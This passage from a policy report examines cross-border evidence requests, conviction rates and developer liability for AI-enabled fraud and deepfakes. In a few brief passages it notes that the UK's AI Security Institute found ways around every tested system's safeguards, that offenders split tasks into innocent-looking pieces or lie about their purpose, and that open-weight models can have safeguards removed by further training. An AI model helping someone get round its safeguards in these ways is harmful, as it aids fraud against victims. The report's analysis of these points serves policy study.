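The number of pending requests fell from nearly 6,300 in February 2016 to about 3,800 in May 2018, then generally rose again. OIA officials thought their improved reputation had attracted more requests. Staffing was also a problem. From the second half of the 2018 fiscal year to the end of 2020, the office hired 80 people and lost 79. It considered 120 to 150 cases per lawyer manageable, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on the two teams had more than 150.

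These figures are more than five years old, and the wait may have changed since. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), which covers 2024, has more recent evidence from requesting countries, in a survey of judges and prosecutors in the EU. Seventy-three per cent named the length of the procedure as one of their three main problems with MLA outside the EU, compared with 38 per cent for requests within the EU.

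The same publication also reports that 76 per cent of EU requests to a group of online companies succeeded, the highest rate since the series began. This much more encouraging figure is compatible with the earlier one because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 10 months (2013) | Estimated average time for a whole request to the US |
| About 4 months (2016–2020) | The FBI's average time on one item within a request |
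| 73% (2024) | EU judicial authorities who named delay as a main problem with MLA outside the EU |
| 76% (2024) | EU requests to eight online companies that succeeded |

The success rate mostly covers requests that police sent directly to the companies, without MLA. American law generally lets companies voluntarily give foreign police account details, but not the content of communications. Police can therefore often get a name and some login records from a large company fairly quickly, but still wait months for the messages.

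The 76 per cent figure is also a limited guide to AI developers. The eight companies include Google and Meta, which received 82 per cent of the requests, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google's success rate was 83 per cent and Reddit's was 10 per cent. Results also varied widely by country, with 85 per cent of Dutch requests succeeding but only 57 per cent of Italian ones. Some of these failures are avoidable, because companies refuse requests that go to the wrong subsidiary, lack a unique account identifier or ask for a "full dump" of data.

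### Data that no longer exists

A late reply is still useful if the company has kept the data. In the SIRIUS survey, 41 per cent of judicial authorities had found that data they wanted from a foreign company was gone by the time they asked. Another 43 per cent had made no such requests that year, so the problem had affected about 72 per cent of those that had. One bad experience was enough to count, so this is not the share of requests that failed. Of the authorities that had run into the problem, 88 per cent said it had delayed, complicated or significantly affected a case.

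If the developer in the Latvian case deleted prompts after 30 days, as Microsoft ordinarily does, the prompts would be gone long before the FBI finished, unless someone had told the developer to keep them.

The Budapest Convention, the main international cybercrime treaty, lets one member state ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request. The treaty gained its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). But police have to know which company holds the data. If they need two months to work out which developer's model a fraudster used, logs kept for only 30 days will already have been deleted.

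Legislators could make companies keep data for longer. An EU directive once required telecommunications companies to do so, but the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, and national laws have differed since. In April 2024 the court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight crime, provided that companies store them separately from other personal data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. In another judgment that day, it allowed access to more revealing phone and location records only for serious crimes and only after review by a court or an independent body.

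Prompts can reveal far more about a person than IP addresses. A rule that made developers keep all prompts for a year would preserve evidence of a few crimes, but also the medical questions and personal troubles of a great many people. It would be easier to defend a rule that made developers keep account and connection records for longer, and let authorities quickly order them to preserve particular users' prompts.

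### CLOUD Act agreements

The 2018 CLOUD Act allows the US government to make agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies. No American judge has to approve the orders, and the investigators don't have to show probable cause under American law. They do need a reasonable justification based on credible facts, and the crime has to be serious.

The United States has two such agreements, one with the UK, in force since October 2022, and one with Australia, in force since January 2024. The UK and Australia cannot use them to target Americans or people in the United States, so British police who trace a deepfake to someone in Ohio still need mutual legal assistance.

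Civil liberties groups opposed the act because it lets foreign governments read messages on weaker evidence than the FBI would need. It also lets them seek interception in real time, which ordinary MLA does not. Supporters reply that the US can make agreements only with countries whose laws adequately protect rights, and that frustrated governments might otherwise force companies to store data locally, where American law would offer less protection. This reply is reasonable for close allies with independent courts, but by the same reasoning the US should not give this access to many of the countries where investigators most need help.

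Latvia can't use this route, because the EU has no agreement with the US. Negotiations began in 2019 and were still unresolved on 11 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery. The US wanted a framework that individual member states would complete with their own deals, while the EU wanted a single agreement for the whole union.

### European production orders

Since 18 August 2026, the Riga prosecutor has also been able to use the EU's e-evidence rules, which let authorities in one member state order a company's representative in another to produce data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. They can also order the representative to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30 days. The rules apply in every member state except Denmark, as McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* explains, and they cover foreign companies that offer services in the EU, wherever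 the data is stored. A company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

A prosecutor can order account details for any offence. Orders for content need a judge's approval and are limited to offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, plus a list of specific crimes.

It's less clear how well the rules fit AI developers. The rules cover online services for which storing or processing user data is a defining component. A chatbot that saves conversations probably qualifies, but other ways of selling access to a model may not. If the fraudster used an app built on someone else's model, the order would normally go to the company that controls the data, which may be the app maker. Police can instead go to the company that processes the data for the controller if they can't identify the controller or if approaching it could harm the investigation.

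American companies also face a conflict of laws, because a European order may require them to disclose messages that US law forbids them to give to a foreign government. The company has 10 days to object. If the authority doesn't withdraw the order, a court in the country that issued it weighs the competing interests and can uphold the order, in which case the company must break one law or the other. The new rules are therefore most useful for identifying the account holder and least dependable for obtaining prompts held by an American developer.

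Many governments were not ready for the change. In March the European Commission sent warning letters to 22 of the 27 member states for failing to report that they had fully implemented the accompanying directive. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other states on the day the rules took effect. The IT system for sending orders was unfinished a week before that, although authorities could use other secure channels.

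An eight-hour deadline also creates a risk, because it leaves little time to check that a request is genuine. Someone who can impersonate a chief executive can also impersonate a prosecutor. Companies interviewed for the SIRIUS study already mentioned that it was difficult to verify who was asking.

Privacy advocates object more broadly that no authority in the company's host country reviews an order for account details first. A prosecutor could abuse such an order to unmask an anonymous critic. For content and most traffic data, the issuing authority usually has to notify the host country, which has 10 days to object on limited grounds. But the issuing authority doesn't have to give notice if it has reason to believe that the offence took place on its own territory and the target lives there. That exception could cover a government pursuing a domestic critic, so the main safeguard would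 be its own courts.

### Two treaties that are not yet in force

The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would extend some of these powers beyond the EU. Authorities could ask foreign companies directly for subscriber information, obtain help faster in emergencies and form joint investigation teams. It would not allow direct requests for content, and it lacks deadlines and penalties as strong as the EU's.

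The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* had 52 signatories in November 2026 but only four ratifications, by Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica. It needs five to enter into force. The US has signed but not ratified it, so a fifth ratification would open American companies' records under the protocol only if it came from the US.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime has 96 signatories and three of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to Propp (2026) in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The US has not signed it. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

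This treaty is more ambitious because its signatories include Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, where some of the offenders who are hardest to reach live. Its supporters see including these countries as its purpose. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime described the treaty as a platform for better cooperation and noted that both allies and adversaries of Russia and China had signed it. It also expected the 40 ratifications to come fairly soon, but they have not.

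Critics worry that governments will use the treaty against people who criticize them. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some states punish criticism of the government that severely. Defenders point out that the text rules out interpretations that would permit the suppression of human rights, and that a state can refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Those safeguards work only if the state receiving the request wants to apply them, so two repressive governments could still agree to help each other.

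Some governments already want to expand the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI. The proposal could also make providers of advertising, technical support and payment services liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism and offences involving historical content. The EU, the UK and Norway have urged restraint. The existing text already applies to crimes committed with AI if the conduct otherwise meets its definitions. Expanding the treaty before anyone has tested it would strengthen the critics' case without obviously helping fraud victims.

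### What faster exchange can and cannot repair

Faster exchange would help most when every country involved is willing to cooperate but the evidence is scattered. Suppose the developer's logs lead to a VPN company in a second country, whose records lead to a rented server in a third. Police can't send each request until they have the answer to the previous one, so all three would take a year at four months each, or about a month at 10 days each. After a year, the last company may have deleted its records.

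A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home avoids creating the records that investigators might otherwise obtain through a treaty. If he instead uses a hosted account opened with a stolen identity, a 10-day order will get investigators the account records sooner, but the name on the account will be that of the person whose identity he stole.

These routes are for criminal investigators, so a victim such as Arup can't send an MLA request or a European production order itself to support a lawsuit. It can ask a US court to order some kinds of disclosure for a foreign lawsuit, but US law generally prevents communications companies from handing over the content of users' messages in civil cases.

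Evidence is hardest to obtain from a state that protects the offender. North Korea has signed the UN convention but is still unlikely to supply evidence against Park Jin Hyok, the programmer charged over the Sony attack. Russia, which first proposed the convention, plans to ratify it with reservations whose extent is not yet known, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Vietnam has declared that it will implement the convention under its own constitutional principles and on the basis of reciprocity and agreements with other states.

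Stricter obligations would not easily solve this, because democracies need the right to refuse requests that threaten their security or would help a government persecute its opponents. Any treaty that gives them that right will also give it to Russia and North Korea.

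## How many offenders are caught and convicted

Very few cybercrimes end in a conviction, though nobody knows the exact share. A case can fail because the victim never reports it, police don't identify a suspect, evidence requests take too long, or the suspect lives somewhere police can't arrest him.

An enforcement rate is the number of arrests, charges or convictions divided by the number of offences, so it depends on which of the three is counted. The best figures for each stage come from different places and years.

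| Stage | Best figure | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| The victim reports the offence | About 8 reports per 100 surveyed incidents of hacking or viruses | England and Wales, 2024–25 |
| Police identify a suspect | 13% of recorded cybercrimes | Germany, 2025 |
| Police arrest someone | About 3 arrests per 1,000 complaints | United States, 2016 |
| Prosecutors charge someone | No good figure for cybercrime; 6.3% of other offences with a victim | England and Wales, 2024–25 |
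| A court sentences someone | About 5 people per 10,000 complaints | United States, 2020 |
| The victim gets the money back | Banks froze a sum equal to about 3% of reported losses | United States, 2025 |

Multiplying these figures together would be a mistake, because they cover different kinds of offences as well as different countries.

### What victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. A complaint is not proof of a crime, and some people file more than one.

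The 22,364 AI-related complaints were about 2 per cent of the total. A complaint gets this label if it refers to AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. A clerk who never realises that the voice on the phone was synthetic won't mention AI, while someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme probably will, even if the scammers used no AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so counting scams that didn't use AI could inflate that figure considerably, although the FBI stresses that many investment victims don't realise AI was involved.

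Only 135 of the AI complaints concerned business email compromise, the category that includes frauds like Arup's. Losses in those cases totaled $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in one week.

The AI count does not show how many of these complaints led to an arrest, and Germany's federal police, the BKA, have no figures on the use of AI in cybercrime. The enforcement rates below are therefore for cybercrime in general, and the rates for AI-enabled crime may be higher or lower.

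Most victims don't go to the police. In Germany only a quarter do, according to Bitkom (2026), a technology industry association. Mehta (2019), in *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime*, collects three widely differing American estimates. The Justice Department estimated that one in six fraud victims reports the crime, and IC3 believed it received reports of 10 to 12 per cent of cybercrimes. But a quarter of American households told Gallup they had experienced cybercrime in 2018, which would mean that IC3 received reports of roughly one incident in 90.

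Changes in reporting can also make enforcement look better or worse than it is. The Office for National Statistics estimates from a household survey that people in England and Wales experienced about 692,000 incidents of computer misuse in the year to March 2025, 32 per cent fewer than the year before. Yet reports to Action Fraud, the national reporting service, rose by 36 per cent to 55,576. If the number of prosecutions had stayed the same, prosecutions per report would have fallen by about a quarter, while prosecutions per estimated incident would have risen by almost half.

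### How often police identify a suspect

German police solved 31.4 per cent of the 126,034 domestic cybercrime cases counted in the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime 2025*, and 2.0 per cent of the 207,888 cases in which the offender was abroad or in an unknown place. A case counts as solved when police know the legal identity of at least one suspect, even if they haven't arrested anyone.

The gap between 31.4 and 2.0 per cent exaggerates how hard foreign offenders are to identify, because part of it comes from how police sort the cases. In most cases in the larger group, police don't know where the offender was. If they then trace the offender to Hamburg, the case counts as domestic. Solved cases therefore tend to end up in the domestic group, and unsolved ones in the other. Combining the groups avoids this problem. Police solved roughly 43,700 of the 333,922 cases overall, or 13 per cent.

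The share of cybercrime cases that police solve may be falling, at least in the German state of Saxony. Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*, a set of police statistics, reports a share of 54.8 per cent in 2021 and 35.7 per cent in 2025. Police solved somewhat fewer cases while the number of cases grew by a third.

Theft, like cybercrime, usually goes unsolved. Police in England and Wales closed 70.8 per cent of thefts in the year to March 2025 without identifying a suspect, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). German police do worse than that with cybercrime, but bicycle thefts are also rarely solved.

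### Three arrests per thousand complaints

The most detailed estimate of American arrests comes from Third Way, a think tank in Washington. Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, in *To Catch a Hacker*, which Third Way published in 2018, had to build a national total for 2016 from several sources:

- 581 arrests for hacking by state and local police;
- 251 cybercrime arrests by the Secret Service, which investigates financial crime as well as protecting the president;
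- 49 to 105 arrests by the FBI, a guess based on its figures for 2015 and 2014.

The stated total is 871 to 927 arrests. The parts add up to 881 to 937, but the discrepancy makes no practical difference. Dividing 927 by the 298,728 complaints that IC3 received in 2016 gives 0.31 per cent, or about three arrests per 1,000 complaints.

The weakness of this method is that the arrests and the complaints cover different ranges of offences. The state and local figure covers only hacking, while the complaints include romance scams, undelivered goods and many other frauds. An officer who arrests a romance scammer will probably record the offence as fraud, so the arrest is missing from the total. Eoyang and colleagues thought that at most 193,700 of the complaints concerned serious breaches or attempted breaches. Counting only those complaints raises the rate to about 0.5 per cent.

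Many arrests are also missing because most police forces weren't yet sending data to the system that produced the figure of 581. According to Mehta, the system covered less than a third of the population. If the other forces made arrests at the same rate per resident, the national total would be about 2,100. Both corrections together raise the rate to about 1.1 per cent, which is more than three times the published figure but still very low.

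Adjusting for underreporting, by contrast, lowers the rate. If one victim in six complains, 0.31 per cent of complaints is equivalent to about 0.05 per cent of offences, which is Third Way's lower estimate. If the Gallup survey is right, the rate is 0.003 per cent of offences.

Third Way compared its result with American police clearance rates for 2016, which were 18 per cent for property crime and 46 per cent for violent crime. This comparison is unfair to cybercrime investigators because clearance rates are based on offences, while Third Way counted arrests. Arresting one burglar who committed 30 burglaries can clear all 30, but Third Way would have counted a single arrest.

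The estimate would be hard to repeat for a recent year because the FBI stopped publishing cybercrime arrests by field office after 2015, and its 2025 report gives arrests for particular operations rather than a national total.

### How many people American courts sentence

Convictions are easier to count than arrests, but it's still hard to count the relevant ones. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) found that federal courts sentenced 2,590 people between 2014 and 2021 for offences in which they used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, a part of the internet reached through special software that hides users' identities. They made up less than 1 per cent of everyone sentenced in federal courts.

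Only 525 of the 2,590 offenders had used hacking, even though the commission counts phishing as hacking. The most common offences were child pornography (28.9 per cent), fraud (27.5 per cent) and drug trafficking (20.6 per cent). The total includes people who sold drugs on the dark web, but not people who cheated pensioners over the phone and took the money by bank transfer, or anyone sentenced in a state court.

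Federal courts sentenced 398 such people in fiscal year 2020, and IC3 received 791,790 complaints in calendar year 2020. That is about five people sentenced per 10,000 complaints, or 0.05 per cent. Changing a single assumption can alter this figure substantially.

| Assumption | Result per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 398 people, 791,790 complaints | 5 |
| Count only people who used hacking (55 to 81 in any one year) | 0.7 to 1 |
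| Use the complaints from 2018 (about 350,000), because cases take time | 11 |
| Assume that one victim in six complained | 0.8 |
| Assume that each person committed 100 of the reported offences | 500 |

Repeat offending makes by far the biggest difference to the result, and there is little evidence on it. Police in Saxony counted 1,251 suspects for 1,575 solved cases in 2025, or about 1.3 cases each, which would hardly change the result. At the other extreme, Indian police arrested six people in December 2025 for allegedly defrauding more than 600 Americans, or about 100 victims each. If all 398 people sentenced in 2020 had committed that many crimes, their crimes would have made up 5 per cent of complaints. That assumption is very generous, since many of them were drug dealers or had committed sexual offences against children, and their crimes would seldom have led to even one complaint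 to IC3.

### Why prosecutors can win most of their cases

Federal prosecutors in the United States convict the great majority of the people they bring to court, mostly through guilty pleas. The conviction rate can be this high even when almost all offenders go unpunished. Suppose criminals commit 10,000 offences and victims report 1,000 of them. Police identify a suspect in 50 cases, and prosecutors charge 10 people and convict nine. The conviction rate is then 90 per cent of people charged, but 0.09 per cent of offences committed.

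Prosecutors also choose their cases, and they're more likely to charge someone when the evidence is strong, for example if police have found the stolen files on the suspect's laptop. Charging a fugitive doesn't hurt their conviction record, because a case without a verdict isn't an acquittal. Park Jin Hyok, the North Korean programmer charged over the Sony attack, still hasn't been convicted or acquitted.

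Some conviction figures are misleadingly low. Eoyang and colleagues cite nine convictions in 2016, about one for every 33,000 complaints, but that figure counts only internet fraud convictions in cases the FBI had developed from IC3 data. It leaves out everyone convicted through other investigations.

It is difficult to calculate any rate for Britain. In December 2025, a member of parliament asked how many cybercriminals had been prosecuted and convicted in each of the previous three years. *Cybercrime* (Richards, 2025), the Ministry of Justice's written reply, gave no number. It said that no offence is legally called "cyber crime" and referred to the ministry's general statistics. The Home Office publishes outcomes for computer misuse cases but cannot link them to the offences recorded in a given year. Even one prosecution for every 1,000 surveyed incidents would have required about 692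 prosecutions in the year to March 2025.

### Offenders whom police can name but not arrest

A case is an attribution problem only if police cannot identify the offender. If they can name him but not arrest him, the remedy has to be diplomacy, sanctions or waiting.

In the German figures, failure to identify is much more common. Police had no named suspect in 98 per cent of the cases where the offender was abroad or in an unknown place. The two failures are hard to separate, though. The BKA explains that legal obstacles and uncooperative foreign authorities can prevent police from identifying an offender even when they have promising leads. If the name is in the records of a hosting company whose government won't help, the case is recorded as unsolved. Some of the 98 per cent is therefore due to a failure of cooperation, but nobody has measured how much.

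SafePay, a ransomware group, has at least 86 known victims in Germany. Police there have secured evidence from 30 servers and found signs that the group may have rented its infrastructure from Russian resellers. A member who lives in Russia will probably not face a German court, even if police name him.

A country that does not prosecute or extradite such offenders is often called a safe haven. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and North Korea is very unlikely to arrest hackers who work for it. Offenders are protected only while they stay there. In February 2025, police in Thailand arrested four Russians, including the alleged administrator of the ransomware group 8Base, at the request of American and Swiss authorities.

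Other countries cooperate more. American and Indian authorities have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations against fraudulent call centres since 2022. About 175 of those arrests were in 2025, but that year the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about the two main kinds of call-centre fraud, with losses of over $2.9 billion.

Even when police correctly identify the person who contacted the victim, arresting that person can be the wrong goal, because they may be a victim too. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to work on cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025.

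Of the people in the United States Sentencing Commission data, 87 per cent were US citizens. This suggests that courts mostly punish offenders they could already reach, but the mix of offences affects the figure. Among those sentenced for fraud, 71 per cent were citizens, a lower share than among people who committed fraud without these technologies.

### Freezing the money

A bank can stop a payment without knowing who the offender is. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an IC3 team asks the receiving bank to freeze it and tries to trace any money already moved to another account. In 2025 the team did this in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58 per cent), including $172 million in international transfers.

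This can require little attribution. In March 2025, for example, the team had a bank account frozen after a house buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to it. The account's owner turned out to be the victim of another scam. The following month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and warned the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

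The 58 per cent success rate applies to a small and favourable group. The team acted in fewer than four cases for every 1,000 complaints, and the frozen money equalled about 3 per cent of all reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which often doesn't pass through a bank that could freeze it. Freezing money also doesn't by itself repay victims, since several may have claims on the same account.

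Victims of small frauds in England and Wales are much more likely to get their money back than to see the offender punished. The Office for National Statistics estimates that victims were fully reimbursed in 70 per cent of incidents with a loss. The share was 85 per cent for bank and credit account fraud but only 40 per cent for the group that includes investment fraud. Banks and card companies, rather than offenders, probably paid most of this money. Seventy per cent of the losses were below £250, so the reimbursement figures are weak evidence of what happens to a company that loses millions.

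The FBI can also warn people before they lose more. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being defrauded. It estimates that this saved them $226 million, though that figure depends on guessing how much more they would have paid.

### Takedowns and sanctions

The BKA now routinely seizes criminals' servers as an alternative to arrest. heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation* lists this as one of four parallel strategies, along with prosecution, confiscating money and publicly naming offenders to ruin their reputation among other criminals. The German government wants to go further, and its interior minister responded to the 2025 figures by calling for more "active cyberdefence", according to Euronews (2026).

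Shutting down a site affects many more users than police could arrest. In January 2025 authorities shut down Nulled and Cracked, two trading sites for cybercriminals with about ten million registered accounts between them. Investigators identified eight people who allegedly helped run the sites and arrested two of them. They also seized users' IP addresses and messages, so the operation may lead to more arrests.

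Police action against a single group may not have a lasting effect. Hive, one of the most active ransomware groups, stopped operating in 2023 after police seized its infrastructure. Hunters International appeared that same year with very similar characteristics, and the BKA considers it a probable successor. Two years later, Hunters International gave up ransomware and became WorldLeaks, which steals data and threatens to publish it but does not encrypt it.

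LockBit is a more encouraging case. It was the world's most prolific ransomware group when an international police operation seized its servers in February 2024. The group opened a new website within a week. That May, American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they identified as its leader, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him. Sanctions don't require a conviction, and they make ransoms harder to collect because victims who pay can face penalties.

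In 2025 LockBit was still the fourth most common ransomware in German police reports and the seventh most common in complaints to the FBI. So the operation did not destroy the group, but LockBit seems to have lost its dominant position for well over a year. The rankings are imperfect evidence of this because they compare LockBit with its rivals rather than count its attacks. Some of the attacks may also be the work of other criminals, because someone leaked LockBit's software in 2022.

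Sanctions alone did not stop Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange that handled many ransomware payments. The US sanctioned it in April 2022, but it was still operating in March 2025, when German authorities seized its servers and American authorities secured about €25 million. According to the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, Garantex processed €14.4 billion in transactions between 2019 and 2023, though not all of that was criminal. The US Treasury later sanctioned the exchange Grinex as Garantex's successor.

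Disrupting one group can also help its competitors. The BKA believes that Akira and SafePay filled most of the gap that other groups left in Germany in 2025. Reported ransomware attacks there rose by 10 per cent to 1,041 despite the action against LockBit, 8Base and others, though they might have risen further without it. Worldwide, the share of attacked companies that paid a ransom fell from 49 per cent in 2021 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to attacks. Takedowns and sanctions may have contributed, but so may better backups, which let companies recover their files without paying.

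## Would making developers and intermediaries pay reduce the harm?

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, punishment deters a crime if the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the offender expects to gain. At Third Way's arrest rate of about 0.3 per cent, deterring someone who expects to make $100,000 from a fraud would take a penalty worth more than about $33 million. If the true rate is nearer 1.1 per cent, the penalty would still have to exceed $9 million.

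Repeat offenders are more likely to be caught, but the penalty needed to deter them remains high. If every offender committed 100 of these frauds and police still arrested three people per 1,000 offences, police would catch 30 per cent of the offenders. But each offender would have made $10 million, so the penalty would again have to exceed $33 million.

Penalties can include prison, which many people would give up a great deal of money to avoid. But the law professors Lichtman and Posner (2004) explain in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that very long sentences are a poor substitute for catching more people. Juries are reluctant to impose them for non-violent crimes, prisons are expensive, and an offender who already faces the maximum sentence has no reason to limit the damage.

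Damages are an even weaker threat. In a 1986 article on the "judgment proof problem", the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it, because they can't lose more than they own. If a fraudster owns $20,000 and has a 0.3 per cent chance of losing it in court, his expected loss is $60, whether he steals $100,000 or $10 million.

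A large developer or bank is easy to find and can usually pay. But if it can't prevent the crime, making it pay only shifts the loss from the victim to the company. Liability reduces the harm when the company can take a precaution that is worth its cost and the offender can't get the same help elsewhere.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

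The Arup fraudsters could most easily have prevented the loss, but the law cannot reach them. Of the other parties, Arup itself was probably best placed to prevent it, because an employee can phone the finance chief on a known number in a few minutes. A bank would have to delay many honest payments to catch a few dishonest ones, and the developer of a video model would have to distinguish a fake executive from all the harmless videos its customers make.

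The answer is different for sexual deepfakes. The person depicted can do almost nothing to prevent them, but an app maker can choose not to offer a function that undresses people in photographs.

Lichtman and Posner applied similar reasoning to internet service providers, which they wanted to hold partly responsible when subscribers spread viruses. In their first example, an employer doesn't need to be liable for a delivery driver who can pay for the accidents he causes, because the two can agree on sensible precautions, such as inspecting the van, whichever of them is legally liable. But if the driver can't pay, the employer may prefer to leave the liability with him, because victims can then collect only what he has. The people concerned may also be unable to negotiate an agreement. Both problems exist in AI fraud, where the offender is out of reach and the victim usually has no contract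 with the developer.

Lichtman and Posner then considered whether the company could control the wrongdoing. They thought an internet provider could watch for unusual traffic, much as a bank looks for unusual card payments, and could slow or cut off a hijacked computer. They also considered whether liability would reduce a harmful activity by raising its price, but doubted that this alone could justify holding internet providers liable.

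Even a company with control should not always be liable. In their view, a telephone company could prevent some crank calls by monitoring its customers, but the loss of privacy and the interference with ordinary calls would probably outweigh the benefit. The same objection applies to the developer of a hosted model, which has plenty of opportunity to look for misuse but would mostly be examining its customers' lawful and sometimes very private business.

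### Is the developer of a hosted model a good gatekeeper?

*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) gives the most influential account of when to make one party liable for failing to block another's wrong. The developer of a hosted model meets some of its four conditions better than others.

One condition for making developers and intermediaries pay is that ordinary penalties have failed to deter serious misconduct. They clearly have for offenders who are anonymous or protected by a government. The condition is harder to meet when police can make arrests, as they did in the $129 million impersonation case. A rule that applies to all misuse would cover those cases too.

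The gatekeeper must also lack sufficient reasons of its own to act. Developers have some reasons, since OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse and ban accounts, and either could lose customers after a notorious crime. Reputation may matter more than damages. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a summary of studies in which the reputational harm from litigation deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. But a fraud victim seldom knows which model the fraudster used, so the developer's reputation may not suffer. Developers therefore probably lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent ordinary fraud, but this is less clear for attacks that make the news.

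The gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the offender wants and whatever else is on the market. The case for developer liability is weakest on this requirement. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested by late 2025, although the best safeguards took longer to defeat. An offender can also use another company's model, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with some further training.

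Finally, the law must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, which is easier for some crimes than others. The purpose of a request for a sexual image of a named actress is obvious, but a request for a polite email asking a supplier to update its bank details could be fraudulent or routine, because accountants write such emails every day. An offender can also split a job into innocent-looking pieces or lie about its purpose, as the group in Anthropic's espionage case did.

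Banks meet the third condition better than developers do. A fraudster who wants a bank transfer needs a bank to make it, and if every bank has the same duty, he gains less by switching banks. The main gap is cryptocurrency. The gap is much larger for developers, because no rule can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### When offenders switch to another model

Suppose criminals use a hosted model to cause $100 million of harm a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year would prevent 5 per cent of that harm, or $5 million, so it is worth $3 million a year more than it costs.

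If 60 per cent of the blocked offenders succeed with another model and do just as much damage, the safeguard keeps $5 million of harm off the developer's own system, but $3 million of it happens elsewhere. Society saves $2 million, which is what the safeguard cost. If 80 per cent succeed elsewhere, society saves $1 million, which is less than the safeguard cost.

The difference between the $5 million and the $2 million is why people who study AI misuse talk about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what the offender could have done with other available tools. A developer's incident reports aren't enough to measure it, because they cover only its own system. Liability can also exceed this added harm. If courts charge the developer for all the harm done with its model, it will install the safeguard to avoid $5 million in claims, even when 80 per cent of the offenders switch to other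 tools.

A safeguard that looks useless when one company adopts it may still be worthwhile as an industry-wide rule, provided that offenders don't respond by moving to open-weight models in larger numbers. Suppose the 60 per cent of offenders who succeed elsewhere are split between 40 per cent who use other hosted models and 20 per cent who use open-weight ones. If all hosted developers had to install an equally effective safeguard, only the 20 per cent using open-weight models would escape it. The $2 million each developer spends would then prevent $4 million of harm rather than $2 million.

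The example also assumes that the second tool is as good as the first. If it is slower or less convincing, an offender who switches may steal less. The more important question is how often offenders switch, and the cases already described give only mixed hints.

Storm-2139's customers used stolen access to a commercial image service even though anyone could download free image models, so they apparently thought the commercial service was worth the trouble. The hackers in Anthropic's case used Claude even though, as Tiffany Saade pointed out, a Chinese state group could have built its own model. Losing access would presumably have hindered both groups at least somewhat.

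On the other hand, fraudsters who want a deepfake can already make one with open-source software or buy one from sellers on Telegram. Criminals have also replaced other services that police shut down, as when Hunters International appeared after Hive. This is only an analogy, since building a ransomware group is very different from opening an account with another developer.

The answer may also change quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of its newest model, and that Chinese open-source models would have them within a year and a half. If he is right, a safeguard on the leading model could prevent a lot of harm for a year or so and much less after that. However, he did not predict which models criminals would choose.

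None of this gives a percentage, so the 60 per cent figure remains an assumption. A developer that bans an account can't see where its user goes next. Better evidence could come from computers that police seize, which may show whether someone tried several models, or from comparing crime numbers before and after a developer tightens its safeguards. Until then, the case for liability is stronger for abilities that few models have, such as advanced hacking, than for common ones, such as writing a persuasive email.

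### Blocking lawful users

A developer that pays for every misuse but earns little from each request will tend to refuse too many. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) illustrates this problem using the example of a company that hosts photographs on other people's websites.

Each photograph is worth $200 to the website's owner. One in ten infringes someone's copyright and causes $1,000 of harm, which the liable party must pay. Two screening programs are available, each costing $20 per photograph. Program A catches half of the infringing photographs and never removes a lawful one. Program B catches 60 per cent but removes 10 per cent of the lawful ones.

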